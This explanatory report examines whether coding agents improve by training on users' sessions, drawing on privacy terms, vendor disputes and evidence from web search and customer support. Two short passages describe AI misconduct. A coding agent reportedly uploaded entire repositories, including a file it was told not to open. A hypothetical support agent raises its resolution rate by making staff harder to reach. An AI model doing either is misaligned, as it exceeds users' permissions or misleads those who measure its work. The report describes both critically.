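GitHub doesn't train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers. But it may train on private code that Copilot processes while a developer is using the tool, unless the developer opts out. Every file an agent reads to complete a task could therefore become training data.

Deleting data later does not undo training that has already used it. Cursor promises in *Security* to remove a user's data within 30 days of account deletion and to leave it out of future training, but it won't immediately retrain models already trained on that data.

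### How much work is left

Cursor reports on its security page that more than 50% of its users have Privacy Mode on, which keeps their data out of training. Willison (2025) quoted this figure in May 2025, so it may be well out of date. It also isn't an opt-out rate, because it includes team members who had Privacy Mode on by default and may never have thought about it. GitHub's notice includes no comparable figure for Copilot.

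The share of users who allow training can also be very different from the share of work available for it. Suppose 55% of users have Privacy Mode on and each runs three times as many agent sessions as the others, because they use the agent all day at work. Cursor could then train on only about 21% of sessions.

Losing a fixed share of sessions doesn't change the loop gain in the small model described earlier. Each round's improvement depends on the ratio of new data to old, so a developer who can use only half the data loses the gain from one doubling, and only once. The loop gain falls if a better agent mostly attracts work from customers whose data the developer can't use. Suppose the developer can train only on individual accounts, which do half of the work, while business accounts do the other half. If an improved model raises business use by 40% and individual use by 10%, total use grows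 by 25%, but usable data grows by only 10%. The next round's improvement is then about 43% of what it would be if the developer could train on everything.

Business use can grow that fast, as spending on Claude Code did at the firm that He and colleagues studied. If a contract rules out training, the supplier earns revenue from that growth but gets no training data from it.

### What the remaining data looks like

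Excluding businesses also changes the mix of work in the training data. As an invented example, suppose business accounts produce 600 of every 1,000 sessions. Of the 1,000, 100 take place in very large codebases, and 90 of those come from businesses. Excluding businesses leaves 400 sessions, 10 of them in very large codebases, so the share of such sessions falls from 10% to 2.5%.

Employers' own rules may strengthen this effect. According to its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, Washington State University requires staff to use a Business or Enterprise licence when they use Copilot on institutional code, unless they turn training off on a personal plan and get written approval in advance. Defra advises against using Cursor's standard mode, in which Privacy Mode is off, for any government work. GitHub excludes enterprise-owned repositories from training, and heise online's *Only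 with opt-out* reports that it also excludes students and teachers who get the Pro plan free.

The training data probably lacks old private code and the comments of colleagues who know it well. The missing work doesn't necessarily come from better programmers, since experts also use individual plans for their own projects. If the online shop in the checkout example belongs to a company with a business plan, the whole session stays out of training, including the colleague's revert. The session can be used for training if the shop belongs to one person on an individual plan, but then there is no colleague to notice that gift cards have stopped working.

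Companies can fill some of this gap with their own employees' sessions. GitHub already trains on interactions from Microsoft staff and plans to add those from its own staff. These employees work in large codebases and review each other's code, but they share one corporate group's tools and habits. GitHub could check how much the gap matters by comparing acceptance rates among individual and business customers. If training on individuals' data raised acceptance only among individuals, the lack of business data would be a likely reason for the difference.

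### Statistics without the code

Developers can still learn something from work they may not train on. Cursor may use "Usage Data" to improve its service, which covers technical logs and what the company learns about how customers use the product, but not their prompts or the agent's suggestions. It already sends event data of this kind, such as the number of requests to Tab, to the analytics company Amplitude, without any code.

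Counts like these can show which features people use, and an acceptance rate could help a company choose between two versions of a model. They don't include a rewrite for a model to imitate or the context in which an agent went wrong. Cursor doesn't specify whether an accept or reject recorded without the code counts as usage data. If it does, Cursor's separate promise not to train on customers' data in Privacy Mode might still cover it.

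### When the agent and the model come from different companies

Many coding products run other companies' models, so two companies see different parts of the same session. When Cursor uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the supplier receives the request, the relevant code and the conversation so far, and its model writes the reply. Cursor sees all of this too, because every request passes through its servers, even when customers use their own API key (a password for the supplier's service) and pay the supplier directly. Its editor also lets Cursor see what the developer does with the code afterwards.

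In the checkout example, the supplier would receive the error from the failed test, because the agent sends it back with its next request. It would also receive any complaint the developer typed to the agent. But it wouldn't see the developer's rewrite of the discount function unless an agent later read that file, so the product owner is in the best position to record such corrections.

Contracts further restrict what model suppliers may do with user data. Cursor's agreements bar its model suppliers from storing or training on data from users in Privacy Mode, though a supplier may keep prompts that its abuse detectors flag. Zed has similar agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GitHub does not share its training data with outside model suppliers, but it may share it with Microsoft, its parent company.

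In June 2026, Cursor's data-use page allowed the company to share prompts and "limited telemetry" with a model's supplier when a user had Privacy Mode off and selected that model. Accounts created before 15 October 2025 were exempt. The page did not define the telemetry, so it is unclear whether suppliers could learn which edits people accepted.

A model supplier has a reason besides revenue to sell its own coding agent. Through Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI and Anthropic can record how a person reacts to an edit as well as what they requested, where the terms allow it. A company that owns a coding product has a similar reason to build its own model. If Cursor collects reactions to edits by OpenAI's model, they are not on-policy data for training Cursor's model, Composer, because Composer didn't produce those edits.

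### Clauses against training rival models

Session data can also be off limits for training because the vendor's agent wrote the code. In June 2025 Cursor banned customers from using its service to train competing models (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). The current terms also ban training competing models on the agent's suggestions, even though Cursor gives customers whatever rights it has in them. The owner of the online shop can therefore sell, publish or rewrite the discount code the agent wrote, but may not use it to train a competing coding agent.

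If a model supplier's contract with a product owner has a similar clause, the clause's effect would depend on how the product owner uses the record. Training a model to imitate the supplier's replies would be the clearest violation. Giving the customer's request to the product owner's own model as a new task would copy nothing the supplier's model wrote. Training on a customer's rewrite is harder to judge, because most of its lines may still come from the supplier's model.

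OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX is about whether such terms will be followed after a competitor buys the product. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and that it would not provide future models in the meantime. Its main reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service.

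OpenAI said that Twitter broke a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said that its next model, Astra, made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used its technology, and that its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands.

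OpenAI did not mention competition or accuse Cursor of training on its models' output. But IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as using access to models against a competitor, which benefits OpenAI's own Codex. The two explanations could both be true, and the timing doesn't favour either, because the contract deadline would have forced a decision around then anyway.

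The withdrawal could give SpaceX more useful data. IDC notes that developers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, and under Cursor's data terms those requests still pass through Cursor's servers. Other developers may switch to Grok. If they allow training, SpaceX would get their reactions to its own model's work.

### Disputes over where the data went

Training terms restrict how a company may use data, which is separate from what its software collects. In July 2026 an independent researcher known as Cereblab found that Grok Build, then SpaceXAI's own coding agent, was uploading whole repositories to a storage account that SpaceXAI controlled. Cursor had not yet taken the Grok Build name. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the tool appeared to upload far more than it needed to answer requests,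 potentially including passwords and proprietary code.

According to Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, a Romanian report based on an investigation by The Verge, the upload in the researcher's test contained the project's full history and a file that the agent had been told not to open. Users could refuse to let SpaceXAI keep their data for training, but this didn't stop the upload. SpaceXAI later said, as CyberInsider reported, that it had turned off default retention for all users on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. The test showed only what left the user's computer, so it couldn't establish whether SpaceXAI had trained a model on that data.

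A second dispute concerns Cursor's customers. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem while the company was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent. They discovered it in the weeks before the agent's August launch, while SpaceX was still buying Cursor. The report describes an investigation, so it is not evidence that confidential data reached SpaceX or was used to train a model. Neither company appears to have published its own account.

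Until the purchase closed, xAI and Cursor had to operate as separate businesses, but their engineers were allowed to exchange data and code to train a joint model, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. A transfer of data would therefore not be enough to prove wrongdoing. Whether the companies did anything wrong would also depend on which customers the data came from, whether those customers had agreed to training, and whether the companies used the data for anything besides the joint model.

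Cursor has confirmed a different leak, in which an outsider stole agent sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, says that the attacker copied the sessions from storage that Cursor shared with its infrastructure supplier Fireworks, using an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. Cursor says that the sessions came only from users outside Privacy Mode, that it had permission to train on them, and that fewer than 0.05% of users were affected.

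A few of the sessions contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's other systems. Most of the sessions dated from 2025, so Cursor had kept many of them for most of a year or longer, far longer than live training requires. The company says the storage is for "historical offline analysis".

The theft also made it harder for Cursor to use its data. Cursor cut off Fireworks' access to every dataset they had shared and moved all its models to other servers. It would need to run any live training like Composer's outside Fireworks.

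## Evidence from web search and customer support

Economists have run experiments on web search that vary how much user data a search engine learns from and measure how its results change. Outsiders can't do this with the session data that coding companies train on. Search companies were learning from their users long before coding agents existed. A search engine with more users gets more data, which should improve its results and attract more users. Customer support is a newer case, in which agents do delegated work, but it is harder to tell whether they did it well.

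A search engine records each query, the results it showed and what the user clicked. Digitopoly (2015) explains that if someone clicks on a page and immediately returns to the results, the engine treats the page as a bad answer to that query, and if the person stays away, as a good one. If the person comes back and rephrases the query, that counts against the whole list of results. When many people type the same query, the engine collects many of these signals about the same few pages.

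These votes require no effort from the user and arrive within seconds or minutes, but silence is as hard to interpret here as in a coding session. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who look up a news event only to check its date. They may find the date on the results page and never click, so a successful search looks like a failed one.

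### What more data adds to search results

The cleanest experiment kept a search engine's algorithm fixed and changed only its data. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. They drew 5,000 queries that German users had typed during one week in April 2020. Cliqz produced results for each query at 12 levels of data, from 0.1% to 100% of its past click records. Several hundred people rated a sample of the results on a seven-point scale without knowing their source.

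For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and raters found its results about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Users typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of the traffic.

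The experiment may exaggerate how much the last part of the data helped with rare queries. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied each page's click count by the share of data it was keeping, then rounded down. A page with a single click therefore lost it even when Cliqz kept 90% of the data, whereas deleting clicks at random would have spared nine in ten of these pages. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that an engine with less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm. These errors work in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

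Allcott and colleagues measured the returns at a much larger company, Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing's recent records and tracked how result quality changed as more people searched for them. They measured quality by how often users clicked the top result, counting only changes that came from Bing reordering its results. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. Going from 300 searches to 1,900 added about 1.5 percentage points, or a little over half a point per doubling. This is the kind of relationship assumed for session data in the small model of the data flywheel, and it fits Bing's records from a query's first search to around its ten-thousandth.

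According to the same estimates, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had access to Google's data. That is about one more successful search in every 77. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that well-known queries benefit from data in the same way as new ones.

Klein and colleagues think that sharing Google's data is probably necessary for more competition, while Allcott and colleagues expect it to have little effect. Logarithmic returns can explain much of the disagreement, because they mean that the same data can help a new company a great deal and a large one very little. A search engine with a thousandth of the leader's data is about ten doublings behind, so at half a point per doubling it would gain about five points from the leader's data. One with an eighth of the leader's data is three doublings behind and would gain 1.5 points.

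Rare queries are an exception for the same reason. An engine may have billions of clicks but only two for a particular query, so a third click still helps. Whether a query is rare also depends on the engine's size, because a query that Cliqz saw once a week may have reached Google hundreds of times. Even at Bing, more than 38.7% of searches in one year were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times.

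Returns to additional data may also fall more slowly when a search engine has more data on each user. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's search data that having more data on individual users made learning across users more efficient. The same could be true of coding agents. If a company knows that a developer rejects every edit without tests, it can give less weight to some of that developer's rejections when it trains a shared model.

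Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data for its search suggestions. When the engine removed this data in a randomised trial, clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues' summary. The algorithm could adjust to the loss, unlike in the Cliqz experiment, so the result is closer to what would happen if a supplier stopped providing data to a company.

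### Do better results attract more searches?

A data flywheel also needs users to use the product more when it gets better. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 people. They offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. The people who saw the reversed order rated Bing's results as less relevant. Bing's share of their searches fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

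Trying Bing had a clearer effect. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. Among users who had accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they could choose freely. Most people had never used Bing and underestimated it, so few would notice if its results improved.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated both halves of the loop together. If a policy moved users from Google to Bing, Bing would get more data, improve and attract a few more users. This feedback increased the policies' effects on market share by only about 1%, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.01 in the small model. Even when they assumed the largest response to quality that their data allowed, the feedback had little effect compared with defaults and misperceptions.

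This is the most complete estimate of a data flywheel from any of the fields discussed here, but it covers desktop searches in the United States, a mature market, and two companies that already had enormous amounts of data. It doesn't show how strong the loop was when Google was small. It also concerns competition for searches people would have made anyway, whereas a better coding agent can lead people to delegate work they would otherwise have done themselves or not done at all.

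### The court case against Google

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The court found that user data improves search results and that Google's contracts to be the default search engine had denied rivals the volume of queries they needed to compete. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the Justice Department's proposed remedies included making Google sell its Chrome browser and share data with rivals for ten years. In September 2025 the judge declined to order a sale of Chrome but required Google to share parts of its search index and some user-interaction data with qualifying competitors.

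The ruling supports the claim that usage data has value, but the court didn't have to decide whether each improvement leads to another. Some evidence suggests that quality has only a weak effect on use. Allcott and colleagues cite internal Google experiments, described in the ruling, which indicated that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Google also spends $26 billion a year on default positions. If better results were enough to bring in users, Google would have less reason to pay so much for defaults, although the payments also keep people from trying a rival.

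### How an A/B test can miss shared learning

An experiment at Amazon shows that an ordinary A/B test can hide the benefit of user data. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023) tested an explore-exploit system for product search, which sometimes shows items with little data to learn from shoppers' reactions, in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*. When they randomly assigned shoppers to the old or the new system, purchases changed by −0.02%, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they randomly assigned queries instead, purchases rose by 0.66%.

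The difference arises because what the system learns from one shopper improves the results for everyone who types the same query. Shoppers in the comparison group benefit too, so comparing the two groups of shoppers hides the gain. Assigning whole queries to one system or the other prevents most of this learning from affecting the comparison results.

Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 probably avoided this problem because it compared two versions of the model. To measure how much training on its logs helps, a company could adapt Amazon's method by training on sessions from a random half of the programming languages its users work in, then checking whether the model improved more in those languages. The test would still understate the benefit, because some of what the model learned would carry over to the other languages.

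### Support agents trained on their own conversations

Intercom, a customer service software company, sells an agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers and passes the conversation to a person when necessary. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes Apex 1.0, a custom model that replaced Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 for writing Fin's answers. Intercom says this setup is a flywheel because its data on customer service conversations lets it keep training models that improve where the current system is weakest.

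The usual measure is the resolution rate, which VentureBeat defines as the percentage of customer issues fully resolved without human intervention. The earliest figure in the table comes from Fin's account of its own support team. The next two come from Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* and a case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Intercom itself reported the gaming customer's results and supplied the benchmark results to VentureBeat.

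| Setting | Model writing the answers | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fin's first trial on Intercom's own customers | Supplier's model | Above 25% |
| Average at the launch of Fin 2 | Supplier's model | 51% |
| Average within 30 days of deployment | Anthropic models | 56% |
| Intercom's 2026 benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |
| Intercom's 2026 benchmark | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
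| Intercom's 2026 benchmark | Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| One large gaming customer, before | Sonnet 4.0 | 68% |
| The same customer, after | Apex 1.0 | 75% |

The table's rows cover different customers and measurements, so they don't show a single trend. If the averages were comparable, most of the rise would have come before Intercom had its own answering model, from better supplier models and improvements to the rest of Fin. In the benchmark, Apex 1.0 beat the best supplier models by only 2 points. The gaming customer gained 7 points partly because Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0, which was almost a year old, and a newer supplier model might have produced much of that gain. No independent group measured any of these rates.

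The resolution rate is also a weak check on the quality of the agent's work. Suppose a customer of the online shop in the earlier example asks why a gift card won't work. The agent suggests typing the number again, which can't help because the checkout is broken, and the customer gives up. The case would be a resolution in a simple count because no staff member had to intervene.

Training on such a count could make the agent worse. Suppose 1,000 customers write to the shop. One version of the agent solves 650 problems and passes the other 350 to staff. A second version also solves 650 but makes staff harder to reach, so 80 people give up and staff receive 270 cases. The first version's resolution rate is 65% by the simple count, and the second's is 73%.

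Intercom's more recent claim is about "confirmed resolutions", which presumably means the customer indicated that the answer helped. That would exclude people who gave up, but also satisfied customers who left without replying. Fin's product page describes a small model that sorts customers' replies into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. The page doesn't say whether Intercom uses those labels as a training reward.

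In customer support, the person who judges the answer is usually not the one who delegated the work. A shop owner delegates to Fin, but the shop's customer decides whether the answer was satisfactory, and may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. A developer who delegates a task and accepts the diff usually has to work with the code afterwards, so their approval matches their own interests more closely.

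Intercom also leaves out what may be the most useful corrections, the answers human agents give when they solve a problem that Fin couldn't. These are equivalent to a developer's rewrite. Intercom trains on anonymised logs of Fin's conversations, but not on conversations between its clients' human agents and their customers (Doyle, 2025). It can therefore learn that Fin failed, but apparently can't train on the solution. According to its announcement, its tests for evaluating models draw on both human and AI agent conversations, so some of that knowledge may influence training indirectly.

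Among published customer support cases, Apex 2.0 comes closest to a second turn of a data flywheel. According to its product page, it builds on what Intercom learned from running Apex 1.0 and achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions with 16.5% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements). But Intercom also used a stronger base model, so the new data may have contributed most of the gain or almost none. Apex 1.0's 2-point lead and Apex 2.0's 8.6% increase are based on different measures and comparisons, so they can't show whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

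### Is cheap checking what makes the difference?

The table compares the three fields on the points that matter most for a data flywheel.

| | Coding | Web search | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | Computing time once tests exist; a person's time to judge the rest | Almost nothing, since users click anyway | Almost nothing to count conversations without a human; much more to find out whether the problem went away |
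| Delay of feedback | Seconds for tests; days or months for reverts and repairs | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a reply; days if the customer has to write again |
| Simulation without users | Works well where tests capture the request | Paid raters can judge results, but users supply the rare queries | Works for questions with an answer in the company's policy; less well for confused or angry customers |
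| How fast returns fall | Unknown for session data | Roughly equal gains per doubling; popular queries level off early | Unknown, because releases combine new data with better base models |

Search has the easiest check of the three, but its estimated loop gain is close to zero. Easy checking therefore isn't enough to make a loop compound. Each extra click also has to give the engine new information, and users have to notice the resulting improvement and respond to it.

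In coding, easy checking can weaken the feedback loop from usage to better models, because tests also let developers train on constructed tasks instead of user data. Clicks are as easy to collect as test results, but only users can supply them. Usage data may therefore be hardest to replace in fields where only users can judge the work and they judge it carefully. Customer support meets the first condition better than the second.

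How easily code can be checked explains the speed of progress in coding better than any compounding of user data does. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one measured loop and on company reports from the other two fields.

Web search is an imperfect analogy for agent work. Clicks can help a search engine choose among existing pages, but they can't supply a better answer when none is good, as a developer's rewrite can. Language models may also apply a correction from one project to many others. Search engines share some learning between similar queries, though including this barely changed Allcott and colleagues' estimates. A model that learns to check for time-zone errors, however, could use that skill in thousands of programs. This could make each record more valuable, but it could also mean that a company needs fewer of them.

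Users of coding tools are probably also more aware of differences in quality than search users are. Most Google users had never tried Bing, while Cursor's customers can switch between models in a menu and may notice within a day that a new one fixes more bugs. Better quality could therefore increase use considerably more in coding than in search, where it had little effect.

Of the lessons from web search, the one about rare queries probably applies best to coding. The equivalent there might be a fault in an old private system that only a few companies run. More records would help most with such faults, which an AI developer can't easily invent. But many of these systems belong to businesses whose contracts don't allow training on their data.
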